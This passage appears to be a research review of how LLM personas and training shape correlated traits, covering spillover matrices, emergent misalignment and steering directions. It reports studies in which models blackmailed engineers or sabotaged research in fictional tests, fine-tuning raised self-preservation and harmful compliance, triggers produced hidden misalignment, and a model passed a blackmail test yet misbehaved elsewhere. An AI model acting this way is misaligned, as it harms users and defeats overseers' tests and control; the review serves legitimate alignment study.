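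Self-reported agreeableness clearly indicated the agreeable persona, with coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4. Sycophancy, measured by whether the model switched its answers to moral dilemmas, had coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32. Risk-taking in the card game barely indicated the self-regulated persona, with coefficients between −0.14 and 0.20, none of them significant.

These results conflict less with Shah and colleagues' than they seem to. Han and colleagues pooled their 12 models, so if a persona made some models more sycophantic and others less, the effects would partly cancel. Switching an answer is also a stricter test than agreeing with an opinion. Finally, a correlation can be high even when behaviour changes little. Granite's correlation was 0.80, but the two halves of its characters differed by less than 0.05 in sycophancy.

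The personas also seemed to change relations among the self-reported traits. In the default persona, models that scored higher on self-regulation also scored higher on agreeableness and openness. When Han and colleagues assigned the self-regulated persona, the coefficients for agreeableness (−1.1 to −1.8) and openness (−2.2 to −2.8) were negative, which they interpret as reductions in those traits.

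However, the regression included all six traits, so each coefficient shows one trait's contribution with the other five held constant. For example, the persona might raise conscientiousness by 2 points and agreeableness by 0.5. If a 2-point rise in conscientiousness normally goes with a 1-point rise in agreeableness, agreeableness would be lower than expected for that level of conscientiousness, and its coefficient could be negative even though its average rose. Conscientiousness did have the largest coefficient in this experiment, at 4.2 to 4.8. Comparing average scores with and without the persona would show whether agreeableness fell. Even then, the result would be a prompt's side effect on another trait, which needn't match a correlation across models.

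Self-reports were also a poor guide to behaviour when the models kept their default personas. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction. So the gap between self-reports and behaviour exists even without an assigned persona, though a persona can widen it by changing one without the other.

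### How much a persona detail matters

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the effect of one persona detail carries over to other models and wordings. They wrote 287 short statements covering 57 attributes, such as age, occupation, risk tolerance and religious belief. Each prompt contained one statement, a situation and two options, A and B. The persona effect is the change in the log odds of A (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's) when only the statement changes.

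A gain is the number by which a persona effect under one condition must be multiplied to give the effect under another. Suppose that replacing a cautious statement with a bold one raises the log odds of the riskier option by 0.5 in a base model and by 1.0 in its post-trained version. The gain is then 2. If every attribute had a gain of 2, post-training would have made the model respond twice as strongly to any persona, and a single gain would fully describe the change. If the gain were 2 for risk tolerance and 0.8 for gender, post-training would also have changed how much the attributes matter relative to one another.

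The researchers estimated gains for seven pairs of base and post-trained models, using 181 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements, and tested the predictions on 45 new questions. Separate gains for each attribute and question type predicted better than one shared gain in six of the seven pairs, but the improvement was statistically reliable only in OLMo 3 and Qwen 2.5. Even in OLMo 3 the improvement was modest, removing about 8% of the squared error that the shared gain left. The first stage of OLMo 3's post-training strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

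Using gains from another model did not help. Zhou and colleagues tried all 42 ways of applying one pair's gains to another, adjusting their overall strength to suit the new pair. They did worse than a single shared gain in 40 cases, significantly in 29. A more flexible version, which could also shrink the differences between attributes, avoided the significant losses but improved the share of squared effects it predicted by a median of only 0.03 percentage points. Because the researchers tested on new questions, this is better evidence than the sycophancy correlations for the claim that networks differ in how they use the same persona information. But it covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and choices between two options.

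### Why gains failed after rewording

The original prompts addressed the model as the character ("You accept moderate risk") and asked which option it would choose. The reworded prompts described a respondent in the third person and asked which option that person would select. In all six pairs tested, gains re-estimated under the new wording predicted better than the old gains, even after the old gains' overall strength was adjusted. In OLMo 3, the old gains predicted 1.5 percentage points worse than one shared gain, while the new gains predicted 2.4 points better. Qwen 3 was an exception because its old gains still predicted better than the shared gain, though not better than the new ones.

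The old gains transferred better under other changes. When the researchers replaced only the four worked examples in the prompt and kept the wording, the old gains beat the shared gain in four of the six pairs. They also tested five models in five country contexts (the United States, Argentina, Germany, Australia and India), all with English prompts. Gains from one country kept 86% to 96% of the advantage that freshly estimated gains had over a shared gain.

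It's unclear why mentioning another country should matter less than rephrasing the prompt. The change from playing a character to predicting one does not seem to explain it, because predictions did not improve when Zhou and colleagues matched this aspect of the prompts in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The two tests are also hard to compare because the country test covered only 16 attributes, all psychological traits, values or emotions, which may be more stable than attributes such as diet or occupation.

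When both the wording and the examples changed, the cosine similarity between the old and new gains was 0.97 to 0.99, but it fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 after the researchers subtracted the average gain from each set. Comparing the raw gains hides this difference because nearly all of them are positive, which inflates the cosine just as it does for factor loadings that share a sign.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two attributes. If the gains are 1.1 and 0.9 under the old wording and 0.9 and 1.1 under the new one, the cosine is

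(1.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.1)/(1.1² + 0.9²) = 1.98/2.02 ≈ 0.98

although the two attributes have swapped places. After subtracting the average of 1, the old differences are +0.1 and −0.1 and the new ones are −0.1 and +0.1, so the similarity is −1. If the two attributes have equal effects in the base model, predictions from the old gains have about four times the squared error of predictions from a single gain of 1.

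Subtracting the average is safe here, unlike with signed correlations, because reversing a scale changes the sign of the effect under both conditions and leaves the gain the same.

The researchers also compared wordings within single post-trained models, which is closer to what happens when a company rewrites a system prompt. The table shows how much of the squared persona effects under the new wording each method predicted.

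| Model | Old effects, unchanged | Old effects with one shared gain | Old effects with separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 28% | 81% | 83% |
| OLMo 3 | 70% | 70% | 75% |

In Qwen 3, rewording the prompts mostly changed how strongly the model responded to personas, and a single multiplier corrected most of the change. In OLMo 3, the overall strength barely changed, but the relative importance of the attributes did. Overall strength and relative importance differ in the same way as slope and pattern in correlation matrices.

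### From gains to correlations

Zhou and colleagues measured how stated attributes affected choices, not how traits correlate. But a short derivation shows that unequal gains can change between-persona correlations.

Suppose a set of personas combines two independent attributes, each with variance 1. One unit of the first attribute raises deference by 1 and lowers candour by 1. One unit of the second raises both traits by 1. The covariance of the traits is −1 + 1 = 0, so they are uncorrelated. If rewording the prompts doubles the effect of both attributes, the covariance is −4 + 4 = 0 and the correlation is still zero. If it doubles the effect of the first attribute only, the covariance is −4 + 1 = −3 and each trait's variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so the correlation becomes −3/5 = −0.60.

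No effect has changed direction, and the personas have the same attributes as before. A tester who used only one wording could therefore report a strong relation between deference and candour that would disappear under another equally reasonable wording.

Extrapolation is even riskier with longer personas. When Zhou and colleagues placed a trait statement inside a full character profile, its effect in base models was only 2% to 10% as large as in a one-line persona. Effects this small are hard to measure accurately, but they cast doubt on whether relations found with one-line personas hold under the long system prompts that companies write. Estimating the gains again for a new prompt need not take many questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and new prompt that Zhou and colleagues studied, the new estimates outperformed the old ones after 16 to 32 questions per attribute.

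### Studies that measure only trait levels

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of a model's behaviour comes from its persona. Chang and colleagues gave five models five personas each (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The 25 combinations answered questions from Reddit and judged which of two replies was kinder, with judgements from higher-scoring combinations counting for more. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the final trust scores and the model for 21%. Chang and colleagues conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

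The 21% is the share of variance due to differences between the models' averages over the five personas. The remaining 79% includes both the general effect of each persona and the model-by-persona term. Suppose model A scores 2 for kindness in a neutral persona and 8 in an empathetic one, and model B scores 4 and 10. The persona's share is then 90%. If model B scored 10 and 4 instead, the share would still be 90%, although the empathetic persona would make B less kind. The researchers could separate the two terms using the existing 25 scores. The split also depends on which personas are chosen, and including an empathetic one in a test of kindness was bound to increase the persona's share. Kindness was the only trait tested, so the result is about trait levels rather than relations among traits.

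In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics, and tested them in questionnaires, essays, social media posts and conversations. GPT-4o judged the written replies. The models expressed moods and occupations more consistently than personalities and political views, and they had particular trouble staying antagonistic or careless. In conversations, traits named in the persona showed no statistically significant advantage in consistency over traits it left out.

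A model can score high on consistency without following its persona. Models tended to come across as happy, agreeable and conscientious unless the prompt or a stereotype suggested otherwise. A model that was cheerful in every persona would get a perfect consistency score for happiness while ignoring the instructions.

The stereotypes hint at relations between traits. In Qwen 2.5 32B, sad personas appeared more introverted, less conscientious and less open than happy ones, and right-wing and authoritarian personas were less agreeable than their opposites. But Reusens and colleagues report the average level and consistency of each trait separately and don't report correlations between traits.

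The personality personas would be well suited to measuring correlations because they combine high and low versions of the Big Five in every possible way, so the assigned traits are uncorrelated across the 32 personas. If extraversion and openness were still correlated in the replies, that correlation would have to come from the model or the judge. Comparing the five models would then show whether they add the same correlations.

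*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, by Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), shows that the level of a single trait can be fairly stable across tasks. Six models steered a drone, prioritised patients and invested money. In each task, a model rated how dangerous the situation was, then chose from actions ranging from cautious to bold. Sun and colleagues estimated how boldly each model acted at a given level of perceived danger, which separates willingness to take risks from failure to notice them. Testers who compare risk tolerance across personas should also account for perceived danger, because a persona that makes a model overlook danger would otherwise seem to make it more willing to take risks.

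Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks (Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 to 1, is 1.00 for these five, with *p* = 0.017). The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Leaving it out makes the agreement look stronger than it is. With all six models, the reported ranks imply that *W* is about 0.62, with *p* close to 0.10. How sharply the models' choices responded to increasing danger was not stable across tasks.

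### The missing within-persona comparison

None of these experiments measures how behaviours correlate within each persona and compares those correlations across many personas. The six factors that Zhao and colleagues found in the behaviour of 80 models describe differences between models, so they don't provide this comparison either. These studies therefore don't directly show whether a model that is least candid when it is most deferential stays that way in another role.

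Shah and colleagues' experiment is large enough, with 4,950 replies for each of 275 characters in every model, but each character has only one agreeableness score, so agreeableness can't be correlated with another trait within a character. The models also had to give a reason for each answer. If the saved replies include these reasons, a judge could score them for a second trait, such as candour, and researchers could correlate it with agreement across messages, separately for each character. Llama would be a poor model to start with because its characters agreed with so few messages that there is little variation to analyse. Qwen 2.5 7B would be better, since its characters' average sycophancy was 0.32.

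## Side effects on other traits when one trait is prompted or trained

To measure how changing one trait affects a model's other traits, researchers have to raise that trait deliberately and record what happens to the others. Shah and colleagues measured the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy across characters, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer made a model more agreeable.

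Hunter and colleagues did this for 24 traits in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised each trait in up to four ways:

- a system prompt instructing the model to show the trait
- eight example replies that showed the trait, placed before the question
- fine-tuning on 50 such replies
- reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own replies and training made the ones that a judge scored highly for the trait more likely

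The researchers didn't use system prompts with the base model or examples with Nemotron, which left 240 runs. They excluded 24 of these because the intended trait barely changed. Fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness or care for the user in either chat model, perhaps because both models already scored near the top. The results therefore show little about how fine-tuning a chat model to be more agreeable affects its other traits.

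### From judge scores to a spillover matrix

For a judge's score *s* between 0 and 100, the researchers computed

logit = ln[(*s* + 0.5)/(100.5 − *s*)]

and averaged the logits over all the test questions for the trait. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

*S*(A → B) = (average logit of B after raising A − average logit of B before)/*σ*_B

where *σ*_B is the standard deviation of B's logits across questions and versions of the model. If raising A increases B's average logit by 0.8 and *σ*_B is 2, the spillover is 0.4.

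The logit stretches the ends of the scale, where scores have little room to change. A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40 to the logit, while a rise from 88 to 98 adds 1.72. The drawback is that a rise from 98 to 100, which could be noise in the judge's scoring, adds 1.63, about four times as much as the rise from 50 to 60.

A spillover matrix has a row for each trait the researchers raised and a column for each trait they measured. The diagonal holds the intended effects, and the other 552 cells hold the side effects. In the median run, the average side effect was about 0.27 times as large as the intended effect. The researchers didn't divide side effects by intended effects, so a run that strongly raised its target trait tends to have larger numbers across its row.

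### Agreement between models and between methods

To see how well one matrix predicts another, Hunter and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between their side effects.

| Method | Models compared | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | All three | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | All three | 0.63 |
| Examples | Qwen3.5-9B and its base model | 0.54 |

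System prompts produced the most similar side effects, even though Qwen and Nemotron come from different developers and Nemotron is 13 times as large. This fits the shared-data argument, since two models told to be narcissistic may fill in the rest of the character from similar texts. Examples produced the least similar side effects, even though the two models compared were close relatives. However, this comparison rests on fewer runs, because a quarter of the traits failed to rise in Qwen3.5-9B.

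Different methods agreed less well. System prompts and fine-tuning agreed most closely overall (0.58). Reinforcement learning agreed more with system prompts (0.52) than with fine-tuning (0.42). Examples predicted the side effects of fine-tuning well in the base model (0.67) but hardly at all in Qwen3.5-9B (0.16). A developer who wants to know the side effects of fine-tuning a model would therefore learn more from fine-tuning a different model than from prompting the same one, though prompting takes much less compute.

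The training texts could explain part of this pattern. All three models learned each trait from the same 50 replies, most of which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written. If the replies that demonstrate cooperation are also cold, every model that learns from them may become colder. The researchers tried to prevent this by scoring each reply on all the other traits and replacing questions that brought in too many of them. They acknowledge that no reply shows just one trait and that they can't separate the effects of the texts from those of the model. Fine-tuning one model on two independently written sets of replies for each trait would help separate them. If the two matrices agreed as closely as those of different models do now, the texts would be an unlikely explanation.

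The researchers also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Nobody knows how much a matrix would change if they repeated the training with a different random seed, and we can't expect matrices from two methods to match more closely than matrices from two runs of the same method.

In some cases, fine-tuning for a seemingly harmless trait raised a harmful one in all three models. The table lists the largest of these increases.

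| Trait raised | Side effect | Average spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | More self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | More compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Risk affinity | More compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | More punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | More self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | More spitefulness | +0.56 |

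These are the largest of many effects, so they would probably be smaller in a repeat of the study. They are less likely to be pure chance because they went in the same direction in three models, but all three models shared the same texts, so a chance feature of those texts could still explain them.

### Drift towards the base model

Many side effects had little to do with the trait the researchers raised. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for almost any trait made the model show less care for the user (−0.99 on average), claim more often to be sentient (+0.72) and comply more often with harmful requests (+0.56). Hunter and colleagues call this average shift "drift". When they fine-tuned the models on neutral replies, designed to show no particular trait, Qwen3.5-9B shifted in the same directions, but less (−0.34, +0.15 and +0.15).

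Qwen3.5-9B's traits drifted towards those of its base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model, and at 0.72 after the researchers allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. One explanation they suggest is that further training of almost any kind undoes part of the character that post-training created.

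Drift changes trait levels rather than relations between traits, because it adds roughly the same amount to a column of the matrix whichever trait the training targets. But it can make two models' matrices look alike. If two models had identical drift and unrelated specific side effects, and the two parts had equal variance, their matrices would still correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. Drift alone predicted the side effects of fine-tuning at 0.58, so the 0.71 agreement between models is weaker evidence of shared trait relations than it looks. Subtracting each column's average before comparing the matrices would give a fairer test, as subtracting the average gain did for Zhou and colleagues' persona effects.

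### Side effects that run in one direction

Some side effects were much stronger in one direction than the other. Fine-tuning a model to be honest and humble lowered its narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning it to be narcissistic barely changed its honesty and humility (−0.08). Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12.

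Hunter and colleagues tested whether side effects are symmetric. For every pair of traits, they used the effect of training trait B on trait A to predict the effect of training A on B. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.18 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for reinforcement learning.

Drift and noise would lower these figures even if the specific side effects were perfectly symmetric. Treating rank correlations as ordinary ones gives a rough estimate of how much drift and noise could matter for fine-tuning. Drift correlated with side effects at 0.58, so it accounts for about 0.58² ≈ 34% of their variance. The fine-tuning matrices of two models correlated at 0.69 on average, so noise can account for at most about 31%. That leaves at least 35% for side effects specific to a pair of traits. If these were symmetric, mirrored effects would correlate at about 0.35 or more.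 The measured correlation is only 0.18, so some of the asymmetry is probably real.

The greater symmetry under reinforcement learning has at least two possible explanations. One is that reinforcement learning uses the model's own replies, whereas fine-tuning uses different texts for each trait, and their incidental content need not match. Another is that the symmetry is an artifact of the scoring, since the same judge, GPT-5.6-luna, supplied the rewards and scored the results. If it gives high narcissism scores to replies that only boast about intelligence, and vice versa, rewarding either trait will appear to raise the other.

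A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 replies and agreed with the first at 0.92 overall and between 0.69 and 0.95 on single traits. This makes an error peculiar to one judge less likely, but the two could share a halo effect. The researchers compared the scores with human judgement only in spot checks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which may help explain why the side effects of reinforcement learning differ.

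Because of the asymmetry, fine-tuning a test model to seek power and checking which harmless traits change with it would miss many of the harmless traits that raise power-seeking. A developer therefore couldn't rely on this test to decide which traits to avoid training in a product.

### Three factors in all three models

Although side effects differed between methods, Hunter and colleagues found nearly the same factors in every model (φ ≥ 0.92, as mentioned earlier). They analyzed 19 of the traits, treating each altered version of a model as one case, with 73 to 89 cases per model. Three factors accounted for about half the variance. The table gives each trait's average loading across the three models.

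| First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism +0.86 | Agreeableness +0.88 | Honesty and humility +0.92 |
| Claiming superintelligence +0.85 | Care for the user +0.83 | Cooperation +0.78 |
| Risk affinity +0.83 | Punitiveness −0.68 | Rule-based ethics +0.75 |
| Power-seeking +0.81 | Care for animals +0.59 | |
| Sycophancy +0.73 | Virtue ethics +0.50 | |
| Claiming sentience +0.54 | Spitefulness −0.44 | |
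| Acquiring resources +0.51 | Neuroticism −0.43 | |

Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics loaded only weakly on the factors. The choice of three factors is uncertain, because the usual test supported three for the two Qwen models but four for Nemotron.

Risk affinity and sycophancy load on the same factor with the same sign. That factor alone would give them a correlation of 0.83 × 0.73 ≈ 0.61. On the invented "independence" factor described earlier, the relation is the opposite, and models that tolerate more risk defer less. Here, interventions that raised risk affinity more than average also tended to raise sycophancy more than average. This pattern is closer to between-persona structure than to the other kinds, because each altered version of a model presents a somewhat different character.

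### How stable factors fit with changing side effects

The factor analysis found similar factors in all three models, but it pooled the data from all the methods. It didn't test whether the traits vary together in the same way under prompting as under fine-tuning, so its result is compatible with side effects that depend on the method.

Suppose that, in each of two models, risk affinity and sycophancy have a correlation of 0.90 across the prompted versions and 0.10 across the fine-tuned ones. If the variances are equal and each method supplies half the cases, the pooled correlation is 0.50 in both models. The factors would match perfectly between models, even though the traits are strongly related under one method and almost unrelated under the other. The researchers subtracted each method's average spillover before the analysis, but this doesn't remove differences in correlation between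 the methods.

Side effects can also differ when the factors are the same under every method. A factor shows which traits move together, but it doesn't determine how far each intervention moves the model along it. For example, a prompt for cooperation might move a model up by 1 on the third factor and up by 0.5 on the second, while fine-tuning for cooperation might move it up by 1 on the third and down by 0.5 on the second. Ignoring small loadings on other factors, cooperation would rise by 0.78 in both cases. Agreeableness, which has a loading of 0.88 on the second factor, would rise by 0.44 under the prompt and fall by 0.44 after fine-tuning. In the formula for persona space, *t* = *b* + *Wx*, the matrix *W* is the same for both methods and only the position *x* differs.

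To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to factor-analyze each method's results separately and compare the loadings. There is not enough data for this yet. Fine-tuning to raise traits gave only 14 to 18 successful runs per model for 19 traits, and those runs supported only one or two factors. Several independently written training sets for each trait would provide more runs and show how much the results depend on the particular texts.

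### The weak match to human traits

If models get the relations among their traits from people, correlations among human traits should predict how changing one trait in a model affects the others. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 match each of the 24 traits to its nearest human equivalent and use published findings about people to predict how each pair of traits is related. The rank correlation between these predictions and the side effects of fine-tuning was 0.32, rising to 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest evidence from studies of people.

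This tests Claude's reading of the human literature, since the researchers had no measured human matrix for all 24 traits. It is also unclear whether the human findings helped, because Claude's predictions reached 0.34 to 0.35 when it could use any approach. Predicting only drift did much better than either set of predictions.

Training for cooperation lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. The human pattern predicts a rise in agreeableness, because cooperation goes with kindness in people. Across all the side effects of this training, the correlation with the human prediction was −0.44. The predicted matrix was also symmetric apart from its signs for lowered traits, so it could not capture cases where training one trait changes another but not the reverse.

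Hsu and colleagues found a much closer match when large models predicted students' questionnaire answers, but they tested how models predict people's traits rather than how models' own traits change under training.

### A verdict on persona selection, and a reply

Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is right about the general direction, because training moves models along axes that partly resemble human personality. They also consider it far from complete, because it doesn't explain why the choice of method should systematically affect side effects.

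A defender could reply that the account allows side effects to differ between methods. If each training example is evidence about the assistant, different methods supply different evidence. Replies written by another model carry that model's tone and opinions as well as the intended trait. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, Hunter and colleagues found that training on ordinary replies from Qwen3-8B moved Llama's traits towards Qwen's (*r* = 0.90), although the same test with Nemotron's replies gave a result no better than chance. Under reinforcement learning, the evidence is replies that the model already produces some of the time. Replies that follow an explicit instruction, as explained earlier, provide hardly any evidence of character.

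In a base model, the side effects of prompting with examples and of fine-tuning agreed well, at 0.67. This favours the defender, because a base model has no settled assistant character, so both methods should work mainly by selecting a character. However, the examples came from the same texts as the fine-tuning data, so the shared texts could have produced the agreement without any selection.

The reply lets the account fit any matrix if defenders decide what evidence each method supplied only after seeing the results. A stricter test would have people rate the training replies on all 24 traits, combine those ratings with the trait correlations across the base model's personas, and publish a predicted matrix before anyone trains a model.

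### Whether trained traits carry over to new contexts

Interest in such side effects grew after 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Hunter and colleagues recount that models that learned to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase were broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present. Fine-tuning can also have side effects other than bad behaviour. *Story Imprinting* describes a later experiment in which fine-tuning on archaic bird names moved models towards a 19th-century persona.

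How far one trait spreads can be quite regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic in one domain, such as medicine, then measured how often they did so in others. They converted each rate to a *z*-score, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1, and fitted the line

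*z*(new domain) = *α* + *β* × *z*(training domain)

For example, if the intercept *α* is −0.5 and the slope *β* is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to 54%.

For each pair of domains, models from different developers fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so when training had less effect on the other domain, it had usually had less effect on the trained domain too. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the lines without one model and used them to predict that model's results, the lines explained a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. In one case, OLMo 3's slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

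Sycophancy was about as common in new domains as in the training domain, whichever layers of the network the researchers trained. Unsafe advice spread less, especially when they trained only the last three layers. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Training only the last layers could therefore limit the spread of unsafe advice but not of sycophancy. The experiment followed one trait at a time, so it doesn't measure the correlation between the two. But a trait that rises by different amounts in different domains varies more across situations than it did before training, which can change its correlations with other traits within a single persona.

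Good behaviour can be harder to spread. Older Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional scenarios. To correct this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

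A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did equally well with a small fraction of the text. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like those in the test did not improve results on held-out audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

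Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can break the relation between its behaviour on the test and the wider traits the test is meant to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anyone who had used the blackmail rate to predict other misbehaviour, because the two were correlated in earlier models, would have underestimated how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved.

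Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports more pessimistically that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training had broad effects, because how far a trait spreads evidently depends on the trait, the training text and how different the new context is. For example, advice about home repairs is much closer to medical advice than an audit of an AI agent is to a fictional blackmail scenario.

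### When the effect of training depends on the persona

None of Hunter and colleagues' matrices compares the same trained model across assigned personas, so they can't show whether spillover changes with the persona. Two other studies suggest it could.

Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the AI's name in the prompt. The model misbehaved considerably more often under a randomly chosen name than as Claude. They suspect that the safety training was tied to the character called Claude, so under another name the model partly reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories.

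*Story Imprinting* ran a more controlled test by fine-tuning the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people giving advice. The adviser was helpful in half the stories and dismissive in the other half. When told not to do something, the helpful advisers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one habit was easier to learn.

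After this training, the default assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations that contained the trigger and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one, so the same training had changed the two personas differently. The result largely held in a base model prompted to play either kind of character.

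The stories deliberately tied each habit to one kind of character, so this shows that training can have persona-dependent effects, not that ordinary training usually does. The ties can also be hard to anticipate. When the characters differed only in which university was named on their mugs and sweatshirts, the assistant adopted the habits of characters with elite university names in 49.6% of conversations and those of the other characters in 21.7%.

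Training on stories can also change how a model's behaviour varies across situations. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. In Mischel and Shoda's terms, the training gave the model a new if-then profile. Any other trait that depends on the user's manners, such as deference, would now correlate with harmful advice within that persona. A test with only polite users would not detect the harmful advice.

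*Story Imprinting* presents these findings as a complication for the persona selection model. A story about two people is not direct evidence about an AI assistant, and no character in the pretraining text is likely to answer "don't" with facts about bees. A defender of the persona selection model could say that the stories teach the language model something about helpful people in general, and that the assistant counts as one. This explanation fits the reversal under the dismissive prompt. It also implies that side effects should differ between any two personas that resemble different people in the training text.

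Once researchers have fine-tuned a model for each of the 24 traits, they could test this without further training. They would give every version a second persona with a system prompt, ask the same questions and compute the matrix again. Testing the 24 trained versions and the original model on Hunter and colleagues' 3,683 questions would take about 92,000 replies for each additional persona.

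## Trait and persona directions inside the network

Researchers can also raise a trait without changing the prompt or the weights. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every word fragment as a list of numbers called activations (3,584 of them in Qwen 2.5 7B). A trait direction is a pattern of change in these numbers that goes with more of the trait. If trait relations are a property of the network, they should show in how these directions relate to one another and stay the same when the persona changes.

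### Extracting, comparing and adding directions

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, use much the same method as Hsu and colleagues. A second model writes five pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt calls for the trait and the other suppresses it, and 40 questions on which the trait should make a difference. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The researchers then compute

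*v* = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The subtraction removes what the two groups of replies have in common, such as their language and subject. Researchers often call the result a persona vector, although it usually represents a single trait.

Suppose a network had only three activations, with averages of (5, 2, 1) in deferential replies and (2, 2, 5) in undeferential ones. The deference direction is (3, 0, −4). If the candour direction is (0, 3, 4), both have a length of 5, and their cosine is

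(3 × 0 + 0 × 3 − 4 × 4)/(5 × 5) = −0.64

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they are at right angles, or orthogonal. With 3,584 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.1 is small but hard to attribute to chance.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

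*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original list of activations and *α* sets the strength. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used this method to steer Qwen 2.5 7B with an altruism direction. When asked how much of $100 to give to another player, the model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Steering away from altruism didn't reliably make the model more selfish, and strong steering that way raised some of its offers. Altruism and selfishness may therefore not be opposite ends of one direction.

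### What would count as structure in the network

Two results together would be good evidence that trait relations are properties of the network. The first is that the angles between trait directions are the same whether the directions are extracted while the model plays a courtier or a sergeant. The second is that steering towards deference has the same side effects in both personas, as the gateway hypothesis predicts.

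If a change of persona applied the same rotation to every trait direction, the angles between them would stay the same, but the courtier's deference direction might have no effect when applied to the sergeant. A tester should therefore compare the directions as well as the angles, and try each persona's directions in the other. The comparison also needs a baseline for noise, which the tester can get by extracting each direction twice, from separate halves of one persona's replies.

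### The main dimensions of roles and traits

Lu and colleagues extracted directions for whole characters from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, they averaged the activations over replies fully in the role and, separately, over replies partly in it. They dropped groups with too few replies and subtracted the average over all roles from the rest. In a principal component analysis, 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles.

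The first component runs from characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant is almost at the consultants' end of this component, but nearer the middle on the next nine. The roles' positions on the first component correlate at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. Agreement is weaker on later components. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89, but Gemma correlates with each of them at 0.61 at most, and Gemma's third component is nearly unrelated to the other two models'. So the models share one main dimension of character, but they can't be assumed to share a whole persona space. Even the shared dimension could partly reflect the list of roles, which was the same for all three models and contained many fantastical characters.

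Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. Conscientious, methodical and calm fell at one end of the first component, and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. This result is closest to between-persona structure, since the model adopts each trait in turn.

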